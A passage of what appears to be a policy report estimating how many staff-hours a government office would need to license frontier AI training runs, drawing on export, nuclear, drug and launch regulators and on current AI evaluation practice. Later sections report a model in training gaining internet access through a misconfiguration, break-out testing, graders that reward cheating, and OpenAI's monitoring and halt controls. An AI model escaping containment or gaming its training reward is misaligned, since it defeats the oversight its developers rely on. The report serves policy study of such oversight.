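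The shutdown could also explain much of the drop in volume. The person familiar with the bureau's operations said that applications fell by 15 percent between 2024 and 2025. Combined with the loss of 43 days out of 365, that would reduce decisions by 25 percent (calculation for this reference), which matches the reported drop. This supports the administration's account only if officers had caught up by the autumn on the work they missed during the earlier pause.

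#### The bureau's defense

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its processing as expeditious, noting that its 62-day average for 2025 was well below the 90-day benchmark and about the same as the year before, despite the government shutdown. It also says it has ended a practice of "rubber-stamping" applications. By its count, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.

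The comparison with 2024 is fair, and on these figures BIS did not become much slower overall in 2025. The comparison with 90 days is weaker because that limit applies to each application, and thousands could exceed it even with an average of 62 days. The Entity List numbers suggest that some applicants now wait longer or get nothing because policy is stricter, which is a choice about exports and not necessarily an administrative failure.

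The staff losses explain little of the rise in the official average. Policy holds are the most convincing explanation for the very long waits that some exporters have reported since 2025, because those waits are concentrated among applications to export to China, and many of those applications seem to stop at the final approval.

### What the average leaves out

The average processing time covers only applications that BIS has decided. An application that has been waiting for a year does not affect the average until BIS approves, denies or returns it.

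An average processing time that counts only decided applications leaves out the hardest cases until the office decides them. Suppose an office receives 100 applications in a year, decides 90 of them in 40 days each, and leaves the 10 hardest undecided. Its average for the year is 40 days. The next year it again receives 100 applications and decides 90 in 40 days each, but it also decides the old 10, after 400 days each. Its average rises to 76 days (calculation for this reference).

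BIS has several thousand applications pending at any time, and that number probably grew in 2025. It received about 34,600 applications that year and decided about 4,100 fewer, if it kept up with new applications in 2024 and the reported decreases of 15 percent in applications and 25 percent in decisions are right (calculation for this reference). Warren asked Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick how many applications the office had received and processed, which would show whether it was keeping up. She also asked whether the committees that settle disputes still met regularly, since a contested application cannot move forward without them.

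The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed US technology companies between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of the companies that answered the question about average review time, 56 percent reported more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported more than 300. Only 22 percent reported an average within the 90-day limit. The median was 210 days for companies with China as a main export market and 135 for the others.

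Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and only seven of those in the comparison did not export mainly to China. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and nearly all had more than 500 employees. Three industry associations with an interest in faster licensing distributed the questionnaire, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Koren, who had recently left BIS, wrote the paper with one co-author. They acknowledge most of these limits and warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

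The second survey comes from the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng) reports answers from 31 companies in July 2026. Two-thirds had waited at least three months for licenses, and 31 percent had waited one to two years for some. Fifty-six percent said that reviews of comparable licenses took one to three months before the current administration.

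This sample is also small, and only 20 or 21 companies answered some questions. The council lobbies for easier trade with China, so its members are not typical exporters. A company with 50 quick approvals and one application stuck for a year would count among those with a long-pending license. The survey therefore shows that several companies have had very long waits, but not how common such waits are among all applications.

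Transport Topics reports that reviews of licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association collected the data from its members, including Intel and AMD. The person familiar with BIS's operations replied that such shipments need a license only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. These applications may therefore have been harder to review than one would expect for shipments to allies.

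The surveys are consistent with the official average. If a tenth of applications took 250 days and the rest took 41, the average would be 62 (calculation for this reference). Most exporters would then notice little wrong, but to chip companies that sell to China, the agency would seem to have nearly stopped working. A training license office should publish how long the slowest tenth of its applications take and how long undecided ones have been waiting, along with any average.

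### More enforcement staff and more licenses

BIS received 23 percent more money for fiscal 2026, but most of the increase pays for enforcement. The fiscal 2027 budget request would add 370 enforcement positions, according to Torres Trade Law. It would also fund the hiring of specialized engineers and technical experts on the licensing side for more complex technologies. Companies in the CSIS survey had complained that BIS lacked people who understood semiconductors.

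Meanwhile, the licensing workload is growing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on November 19, requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also restricts shipments to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. To limit the number of applications, the bureau exempts chips going to US-headquartered companies in the five countries if they meet reporting requirements.

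The State Department, which licenses weapons exports, is going further in the same direction. It decided about 25,000 applications in fiscal 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*, it plans a general license for shipments of certain defense goods to highly trusted governments. It also plans to presume approval for qualifying applications without administrative errors, and to decide within 50 days where practicable, down from the current target of 60.

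### Why training runs are harder to standardize

Export officials can sort most applications before they study them in detail. The product already exists, and its specifications determine its place on a control list with ten categories. Officials can check the destination and the buyer against government lists of restricted countries and organizations. For many combinations of product and destination, policy also sets a starting point, such as a presumption of approval or denial. Reviewers then mainly check whether anything about the sale is unusual.

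When a developer applies for a license to train a model, the model does not exist yet. The developer can easily state the size of the training run in FLOP, but nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do, so no control list can classify it by its capabilities. The buyer's identity settles many export cases, but training runs have no close equivalent. Officials could consider how well a developer protects its models and whether it has kept earlier promises, but even a trustworthy developer can train a dangerous model by accident.

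Precedent is also less useful for reviewing training runs. When Defense officials review an export application, they search earlier licenses for similar cases. They have a close match if an exporter ships the same laser to the same institute every year. A frontier developer starts a large run because it expects the model to do things that earlier models could not, so the most important part of its application has no precedent.

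Changes after approval would also add work. Under the export regulations, some changes need no new license, such as a lower price or a new address for the buyer in the same country. An office licensing training runs could similarly exempt restarts after hardware failures. But developers also change the data, the settings and the amount of reinforcement learning during a project, and officials could not always tell from the size of a change whether it would affect the model's capabilities.

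Under its validated end-user program, BIS can approve trusted foreign facilities to receive certain goods without a separate license for each transaction. This approval resembles the credential for laboratories that some readers find in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The program works best when an approved facility keeps using similar equipment for similar purposes. BIS can withdraw the approval, as it did for three facilities in China at the end of 2025.

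At a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, many training-run applications would cover repeated experiments or small updates to models that officials already knew, and an office could approve these in batches or by rule. Frontier runs are more like proposals to sell advanced chips to China, which BIS has to judge case by case. Companies report that those proposals face some of the longest waits at BIS.

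## How much work does one review take at regulators with few, complex applications?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has spent an average of about 180,000 staff-hours certifying a new reactor design, about 20,000 times the roughly nine hours BIS spends on an average export application (calculation for this reference). The NRC can spend that long because few companies apply. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, also handle small numbers of complicated applications. The central estimate for 2026 is 32 training runs, so an office licensing frontier training would have a caseload closer to theirs than to that of BIS.

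### Hours per application

The NRC has the best figures, because it bills applicants by the hour. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) lists the staff-hours that completed reviews took:

| Type of review | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design certification (6 reviews) | 108,000 | 179,395 | 257,104 |
| Combined license (8 sites) | 44,269 | 89,261 | 178,160 |
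| Early site permit (6 reviews) | 14,626 | 29,104 | 64,940 |
| License amendment | 30 | 263 | 1,819 |

A design certification approves a reactor for use at any suitable site. A combined license lets a company build and run reactors at one site, and an early site permit approves a site before the company picks a reactor. An amendment changes an existing license. The hours exclude discussions before the application arrives and work by contractors, who cost an average of another $5 million per combined license.

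These large reviews are rare. Between the mid-1990s and early 2022, the NRC certified seven designs and finished reviewing eight applications for combined licenses, according to *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022). That is about one review every two years (calculation for this reference).

The FDA publishes the costs of its reviews but not the hours. Its *Standard Costs (in thousands of dollars) for Components of the Process* lists a fiscal 2017 cost of $5.3 million for reviewing a drug with a new active ingredient, $1.5 million for one with new clinical data but no new ingredient, and $0.8 million for one with neither. These costs include rent and overhead, as does the $317 an hour that the NRC charged in fiscal 2024. If an hour at the FDA cost between $150 and $300 in 2017, the three kinds of review took about 18,000 to 36,000, 5,000 to 10,000,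 and 2,800 to 5,700 hours (calculations for this reference; the hourly cost is an assumption).

The FDA expected 133 applications for new drugs and biological medicines in fiscal 2025, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. For a drug with a new active ingredient, Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates* gives the FDA's review target as 12 months from receipt, or 8 months for a priority review. The FDA can add three months if the company makes major changes to its application. In fiscal 2025, the FDA met 8 of its 10 review goals.

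Public sources on the FAA's launch licenses cover delays at length but don't give staff-hours. The law allows the agency 180 days for a decision. If two to ten people worked on one application full time for all 180 days, the review would take 1,500 to 7,400 hours (calculation for this reference, with a guessed team size). David Cavossa, who heads the industry's Commercial Spaceflight Federation, complained that every license under the current rules, known as Part 450, had taken significantly longer than 180 days. Ex Terra's *Industry Critical of the FAA for Space Launch Licensing Delays* also reports that he objected to the FAA not counting the time spent on mandatory discussions before the application.

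The number of launches is a poor guide to the FAA's licensing work, because one license can cover many launches of the same vehicle. FLYING, an aviation magazine, reports that commercial operators carried out 137 launches and landings in a record year and that the FAA projects close to 300 a year by fiscal 2028. But the GAO found only 22 environmental reviews behind current license applications.

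| | NRC | FDA | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | About one full review every two years, mid-1990s to 2022 | 133 expected in fiscal 2025 | No count available |
| Hours per application | 89,000 for an average combined license, 179,000 for a design certification | 18,000–36,000 for a new active ingredient (estimated from costs) | 1,500–7,400 (guess) |
| Target | 18 months for new advanced reactors | 12 months, or 8 for priority reviews | 180 days |
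| Actual time | 18 months for the safety review of the Kemmerer plant | 8 of 10 goals met in fiscal 2025 | Over 180 days for every Part 450 license, by the industry's account |
| Who pays | Applicants and existing license holders | Companies, through fees, and Congress | Traditionally Congress |

### A reactor permit from start to finish

In March 2026, the NRC gave TerraPower permission to build a reactor near Kemmerer, Wyoming. It was the first commercial reactor in the United States in over 40 years not cooled by ordinary water. It uses liquid sodium instead, so much of the NRC's experience with water-cooled plants did not apply.

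Before applying, TerraPower sent the NRC white papers and topical reports, each of which settles one technical question so that later applications can refer to the answer. NRC staff also checked whether the application was ready to submit. TerraPower applied on March 28, 2024, and the NRC accepted the application for detailed review on May 21.

Three weeks later, the NRC sent TerraPower its *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024). The agency expected the review to take about 27,000 staff-hours and $4 million of contractors' help. It planned to finish the environmental review in May 2026 and the safety review in August 2026. The schedule depended on TerraPower answering questions within 30 days, or 45 days in a second round.

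One group of reviewers then examined the preliminary design while another studied the plant's effects on its surroundings. The staff had to review 13 topical reports at the same time. The letter mentions these as competing work, so their hours probably come on top of the 27,000. In October and November 2025, an independent committee of reactor experts examined the novel parts of the design and the staff's findings. The staff completed the environmental review in October and the safety review in November. The Commission, which makes the final decision, still had to hold a hearing. The estimate left out the staff's work on that hearing. *Hermes Construction Permit Application Mandatory Hearing Resource Estimate* (Hiser, 2023) estimates about 1,500 hours of such work for an earlier test reactor.

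*Full Speed Ahead* (Cowboy State Daily, 2026) reports that, according to the NRC, the safety review came in 11 percent under budget and the environmental review 25 percent under. If staff-hours fell in line with the budget, the two reviews together took between 20,000 and 24,000 hours, equivalent to 14 to 16 people working on nothing else for a year. If contractors cost as much per hour as NRC staff, the $4 million planned for them would have paid for another 12,600 hours, nearly half the staff's own planned hours (calculations for this reference).

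*Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (King, 2025) attributes the early finish to changes in how the staff worked. A small core team led the review, and reviewers relied heavily on audits, in which they read the company's internal documents and discussed them with its engineers. The NRC's lawyers concentrated on the riskiest sections, and the environmental statement was about a third of the usual length. King, who gave this explanation, was then running the NRC's day-to-day operations, and the White House had been pressing the agency to license reactors faster. The case shows that the NRC can do such a review in fewer hours than it planned, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the reviewers missed anything.

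Also, the permit only lets TerraPower build the plant. The NRC has not approved the safety of any design feature, and the company needs an operating license before it can start the reactor. The independent committee listed subjects to examine in the operating license review, including sodium fires and the passive cooling system. A license to train a model would similarly cover a plan, and officials could leave some of the harder questions until the developer wanted to deploy the model.

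### What makes a review long

The NRC's review of NuScale's small reactor shows how many hours a review can take when a design is new and unfinished. NuScale submitted a 12,000-page application at the end of 2016, and the NRC also had access to more than 2 million pages of supporting documents, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*. The first phase of the review alone took 115,000 hours, according to Modern Power Systems. The whole technical review took 42 months.

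NuScale applied before it had finished designing the pipes or testing a new valve in the emergency cooling system. When tests led to changes in the valve, NuScale had to redo some of its safety analysis and the NRC had to review it again. The staff kept a list of 29 especially hard issues, several of which were hard because the evidence the staff needed did not exist yet.

Questions to the applicant caused further delays. The NRC proposed that NuScale answer within 30 days, but NuScale asked for 60 and met that deadline for only about 70 percent of the questions on its main application. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues, so reviewers could not finish drafts of important chapters. The NRC's staff later concluded that they should have held audits before sending some of their written questions.

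The NRC also caused some of the extra work. It divided the application among many specialist branches, and reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole plant, so some spent more time on minor points than the risk justified. The agency gave NuScale no estimate of the total hours. It also had no good way to compare hours spent with progress, and it did not notice early enough that it had gone over its internal estimates.

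NRC rules require protection against "credible" accidents without defining the word, and reviewers interpreted it differently. NuScale complained that this made the review longer and less predictable. The NRC replied that a single definition might not suit every design. A rule requiring officials to refuse licenses for runs likely to produce "dangerous capabilities" would have the same problem.

The FDA also often reviews an application more than once. In the first round, it approved 76 percent of the priority applications filed in fiscal 2024 and 68 percent of the standard ones, according to preliminary figures. Some of the rest will never be approved, but companies will resubmit others with new data for another review, which has its own six-month target.

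The FAA's experience suggests that new rules can slow reviews even when they are meant to simplify licensing. The agency introduced Part 450 to replace several sets of launch regulations with one, and companies have complained about slow licensing ever since. According to the Congressional Research Service, others expect the new process to become faster than the old one as it becomes routine. FLYING's *Watchdog*, citing a GAO audit, reports that the FAA also has trouble filling specialist posts and takes up to two years to train new staff. An office that licenses AI training runs would start with both new rules and new staff.

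### How much a second application saves

Kairos Power's two test reactors in Tennessee, Hermes 1 and Hermes 2, give the clearest comparison. Both use the company's molten-salt-cooled design. The NRC took 25 months from accepting the Hermes 1 application to issuing the permit, according to Power Magazine. For Hermes 2, it took 14 months, from September 2023 to November 2024.

Hermes 2 differs from the first Hermes in having two reactors instead of one, an additional salt loop in each, a shared turbine, and a planned life seven years longer. The NRC expected to reuse as much of the first review as it could and study the differences. Its *Hermes 2 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule and Resource Estimate* (2023) estimated that the review would take 10,000 staff-hours and only $75,000 of contractors' help.

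Even that estimate was too high. The head of the NRC's reactor office said the safety review had used about 60 percent fewer resources than expected, in a press release from the NRC (2024). *NRC Issues Safety Evaluation Supporting the Construction Permit Application*, an update from GAIN, a government program that supports nuclear companies, gives a lower figure of about 40 percent. If the savings apply to the whole estimate, Hermes 2 took between 4,000 and 6,000 staff-hours (calculation for this reference). This isn't comparable to Kemmerer's 20,000 to 24,000, because Kemmerer is a full-size power plant. But the NRC had recently reviewed a similar design and still overestimated the work by two-thirds or more.

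NuScale's second application, for a design that raised each reactor's output to 77 megawatts, saved less time. The NRC finished the review in May 2025, about 29 months after NuScale completed its application. The first design took 44 months from application to final safety report. The NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review* gives the dates for the second design.

| First application | Later application | Change | Reduction |
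|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 1 | Hermes 2 | 25 to 14 months | 44% |
| NuScale's first design | NuScale's larger design | 44 to 29 months | 34% |
| Drug with a new active ingredient | Drug with clinical data but no new ingredient | $5.3 million to $1.5 million | 71% |
| Drug with a new active ingredient | Drug without clinical data | $5.3 million to $0.8 million | 84% |

The reductions were calculated for this report. The reactor figures measure months rather than hours of work, and the two can fall at different rates. The drug figures compare averages for different kinds of application, so part of the reduction may come from simpler products. From fiscal 2003 to 2017, reviewing an application with clinical data but no new ingredient cost 26 to 59 percent as much as reviewing one with a new ingredient, depending on the year.

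Reusing earlier reviews saves the most work when reviewers don't have to examine a whole question again. The GAO found that 19 of the 22 environmental reviews for launch and reentry licenses built on earlier ones. For training runs, the best candidates for reuse would be reviews of a developer's security, its internal procedures for halting a run, and the data center. Officials could examine these once and then only check for changes. They would still have to assess what a larger model might be able to do.

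Reviews can become more expensive even as a regulator gains experience with similar applications. At the FDA, reviewing a drug with a new active ingredient cost $2.0 million in fiscal 2004 and $5.3 million in 2017. General prices rose by about 30 percent over that period, so the real cost roughly doubled (calculation for this reference). Reviewers may have asked for more evidence as science advanced, and companies may have sent more. An AI licensing office's reviews could also become more expensive as it learned of new ways models go wrong.

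### Who pays for the reviews

Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, apart from certain excluded activities. The amount to be recovered in fiscal 2026 is $818.8 million, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Only $188.2 million comes from charges for particular services, such as reviews and inspections. Companies that already hold licenses pay the rest in annual fees.

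The NRC now charges a standard rate of $337 an hour for reviews. If it earned all its service charges at that rate, they would pay for about 558,000 hours, or the work of 377 people at the 1,481 productive hours a year that the agency assumes (calculation for this reference), which is close to the 1,500 hours used in this report. The rate rose almost 6 percent in a year, mainly because staff left and the agency had to spread its overhead over fewer hours. Developers of advanced reactors pay less than half the standard rate. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) reports proposed rates of $154 for these developers and $336 as the standard.

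Developers could easily afford such fees for the largest training runs. At $337 an hour, a review as long as the one planned for Kemmerer would cost $9.1 million, or 4 to 9 percent of the $100 to $210 million it costs to rent chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The same hourly rate would be prohibitive for small runs. A 30-hour review would cost about $10,000, more than the $4,000 to $8,000 a university would pay for the chips to train a model at 10^22 FLOP (calculations for this reference).

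Fees from drug companies helped the FDA nearly double its drug review staff, from 1,277 full-time equivalents in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004. The fee for a new drug application was $100,000 when the system began in 1992 and has since passed $4 million, according to the Pink Sheet's *The $4 Million NDA*. Companies also pay annual fees for approved drugs.

A new AI office could copy the charges per application, but it would have only a few companies to share an annual fee. If it relied on application charges alone, its income would fall whenever developers postponed their runs, but it would still have to pay its specialists. Congress would therefore probably have to cover its costs in the early years. Fees also give an agency a reason to please the companies that pay them, which is a particular concern when there are only 5 to 15.

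For applications it accepts from October 1, 2026, the NRC sets a maximum charge at the start and can raise it only if the applicant causes substantial delay or extra work, which could include poor or late answers to questions. If the technology turns out to be harder to review than expected, the maximum stays the same. The NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026) tells staff to base their estimates on past reviews or, where there are few of those, on recent comparable ones. An office that had never reviewed a training run would have neither, and if it set caps too low, its reviewers would be under pressure to stop early on the most novel applications.

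### How far the comparison holds for AI training

Reactor and drug reviewers have broad agreement on what counts as evidence, which AI reviewers would lack. The NRC has published guidance on the accidents a conventional plant must withstand and ways to show that it can. The FDA asks for clinical trials, and companies plan them years ahead to meet its requirements. Reviewers at both agencies may disagree about the results, but they seldom have to devise the tests themselves.

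Without settled tests, reviewing a training run could take more hours than you would expect from its paperwork. Officials would have to decide which evidence to accept and then defend that choice to the developer, probably several times in the first year. For example, when TerraPower applied for its Kemmerer reactor, it was the first power reactor applicant to use a new method of choosing which accidents to analyze, and it needed 13 topical reports reviewed alongside its application. For a training run that aims at new capabilities, most of the important questions could similarly lack settled tests.

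Other differences also reduce the work. A training run has no pipes, valves or earthquake protection to check. It usually takes place in an existing data center, so officials would not need an environmental study for each run. They could also stop a run partway if tests gave unexpected results, so it is less important to settle everything beforehand.

The application would probably be much smaller too. NuScale spent over 2 million labor-hours preparing its application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. That is at most 17 hours of company work for each hour of agency work, based on the 115,000 hours of the review's first phase, or 11 hours based on the NRC's average for design certifications. If a developer had 20 people work for half a year on the safety case for a large run, a total of 15,000 hours, the review would take roughly 900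 to 1,400 hours at those ratios (calculation for this reference, with an invented team size). AI reviews might well take more agency time per hour of company work, since a short document that makes an untested claim can take longer to check than a long one full of measurements.

Time also limits how much work a review can involve. Reactor companies plan for years of review. The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute complained in a letter that NuScale had paid $12 million in fees over eight years of discussions before it applied (NEI 2018). AI developers, by contrast, start their next large run within months. Ten reviewers working full time for 60 days can put in about 2,500 hours (calculation for this reference). A larger team could do more, but some questions have to wait for the answers to others, and several teams may need the same few specialists. NuScale warned the NRC that the expert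 committee's thorough approach had worked only because no other advanced design was under review.

The closest match at the FDA may be the application to begin testing a drug in people. As with a training license, officials must decide whether to allow an experiment before anyone knows the result. The FDA put the cost of reviewing one application at $619,200 in fiscal 2017, about 12 percent of the cost of a full review for a new active ingredient. At the same $150 to $300 an hour, that is 2,100 to 4,100 hours (calculations for this reference). The comparison is imperfect because drug companies test on animals first, and a trial starts with a few volunteers.

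A reasonable planning range for reviewing a developer's first frontier application is 1,000 to 10,000 staff-hours. The lower end fits a complete application under rules that leave most safety questions until deployment. The upper end fits a review in which officials have to work out their tests as they go, and is less than half of what the Kemmerer review took. A later run by the same developer would take 500 to 5,000 hours if it needed half the work, a saving within the range for reactors and drugs. Both ranges are judgments made for this report.

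Reviewing further training of a model that already has a license could take far fewer hours if officials treat it like an amendment. The FDA's reviews of changes to approved drugs took about 170 to 330 hours when they involved no new clinical data, again assuming $150 to $300 an hour (calculation for this reference). The NRC's amendments averaged 263 hours but ranged from 30 to 1,819. A round of reinforcement learning that gave a model new capabilities would belong near the top of the NRC's range or need a full review.

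## Who can assess a training run today, and how long does an assessment take?

As far as is publicly known, no government reviews frontier training runs before they start. The US and UK governments have small teams that test models around the time of release, and China approves AI services before companies can offer them to the public. The closest work to a licensing review is done by outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, who began examining training and internal use in autumn 2026. One of those assessments takes six people four months, or about 3,000 staff-hours (calculation for this reference). That is within the 1,000 to 10,000 hours suggested above for a developer's first application.

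### What a reviewer would have to judge

When evaluators test an existing model, they typically give it questions or scenarios and analyze its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Some tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and others for bad behavior, such as lying. Before a run starts, officials would have only the developer's plan and whatever earlier or smaller models the developer let them test. From these they would have to judge:

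- how much compute and what data the run will use;
- what the model will probably be able to do afterwards;
- how well the developer protects the parameters against theft;
- whether the model could reach outside systems while it trains;
- what would make the developer stop the run, and who decides.

Planned compute is the easiest part of an application to check, because officials can compare it with the number of chips and the schedule. Data takes longer to check. In reinforcement learning, much of the data consists of tasks and automatic graders, and a poorly designed grader can reward the model for cheating. OpenAI recommends that developers check these datasets both by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the graders to penalize cheating, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. A reviewer would have to sample the tasks to see whether a developer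 had done this.

Expected capabilities are the hardest to judge. OpenAI favors basing capability limits on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. Even with a verified forecast of perplexity, a reviewer would have to guess what it meant for a particular skill such as hacking.

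Protecting the parameters and containing the model are both mainly computer security problems, and written plans are weak evidence that a developer has solved either. On September 20, 2026, a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, gave a model in training at OpenAI limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A reviewer who had read only the description of the network would probably have missed the misconfiguration. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Officials could ask to see the results of such attempts, or run their own.

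Stopping conditions are easier to test. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system flagging a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, its teams have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI has also built a central control that can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds. An official could ask for a demonstration, which might take an afternoon. Deciding whether the monitors would detect the right things would take much longer.

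Reinforcement learning runs are easier to review than pretraining runs because they start from an existing model. Officials can test that model and ask how much further training is likely to change it. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check its safeguards. A licensing office could require the same kind of evidence. Before pretraining, the best officials can do is test an older or smaller model, which may lack the capabilities that worry them.

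Developers' own rules seldom call for an assessment before training starts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), found that companies typically planned to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after deployment. Legal requirements also focus on later stages. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows California and EU law, the company assesses the risks of models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

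### What governments can test now

The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also counts half of a two-year loan, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The two funding comparisons imply a British budget of $80 to $90 million (calculation for this reference).

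| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Models assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $80–90 million (implied) | More than three times CAISI's | More than 30 in the two years to late 2025 |
| CAISI | $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| EU AI Office | No separate figure available | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists | No count available |
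| METR | No figure available | Six people embedded at Anthropic; no total available | No count available |

None of the four appears to publish how many staff-hours an assessment takes, but CAISI's budget gives a rough upper limit. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about 16 a year since its creation in late 2023. If it had spent its whole $10 million annual budget on them, each would have cost about $625,000, enough for some 1,850 hours at the NRC's rate of $337 an hour (calculation for this reference). The real figure is probably lower, since CAISI also does research and helps develop standards. However, experts from other agencies take part in some evaluations, and this estimate doesn't include their hours.

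Sixteen evaluations a year is half the central estimate of 32 training runs above 10^26 FLOP in 2026. The recent pace may be faster, because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't make agreements with CAISI until 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI made new ones in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the evaluations mostly test for specific dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They don't assess how a developer plans to contain a model during training.

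Official time limits are weak evidence of how long such tests take. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the shorter period was a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not judge whether 30 days was enough for the tests.

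Some problems with the tests would remain even if evaluators had more time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on testing agents, told the Associated Press that evaluators who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Evaluators have to look at every step, which could make an assessment much longer for agents that take thousands of steps, unless other AI systems do most of the reading.

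#### When test results do not decide the case

In June 2026, the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security fears. CAISI seems to have tested Fable only days before, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on the decision, which cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders shaped. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary testing program had become an involuntary licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. He expected that officials without a standard would refuse every request for a general release.

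Access to the models has since returned, so Ball's prediction was too strong. But missing criteria can still delay a review, as undecided policy seems to have delayed reviews of chip exports to China.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have long used safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as an argument that a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, which it defines as including training and fine-tuning.

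On September 28, 2026, OpenAI took a similar position on its own training, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The reviewers would include a research director or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

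A licensing office could base much of its application form on these guidelines. They cover the quality of the training tasks, tests of the model's behavior, containment, monitoring, tamper-proof records and the means to pause a run or return to an earlier version. They also include "pre-mortems", in which staff set out in advance how the run could go wrong. But they apply only to reinforcement learning, so a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP could start without a document covering these points.

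Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that doing all of this would be a huge improvement on current practice but still not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about methods that depend on listing the risks. He also wanted a model's attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even if safeguards stopped it. That change would be especially valuable to an outside reviewer, because failed attempts are probably more common than successful ones and would give earlier warning.

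By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company says these requirements slow its releases. It had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. These periods include time for fixing problems, so they are poor estimates of how long a review takes, but they show that two leading developers have recently accepted delays of weeks.

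OpenAI has since proposed requiring every company to prove that its safeguards are adequate each time its models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. At the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not specify who would enforce this or what governments would do. If a public office received these safety cases, it could check an existing argument instead of building its own from raw data, which should save many hours, but the office would depend heavily on what the developer chose to include.

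### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

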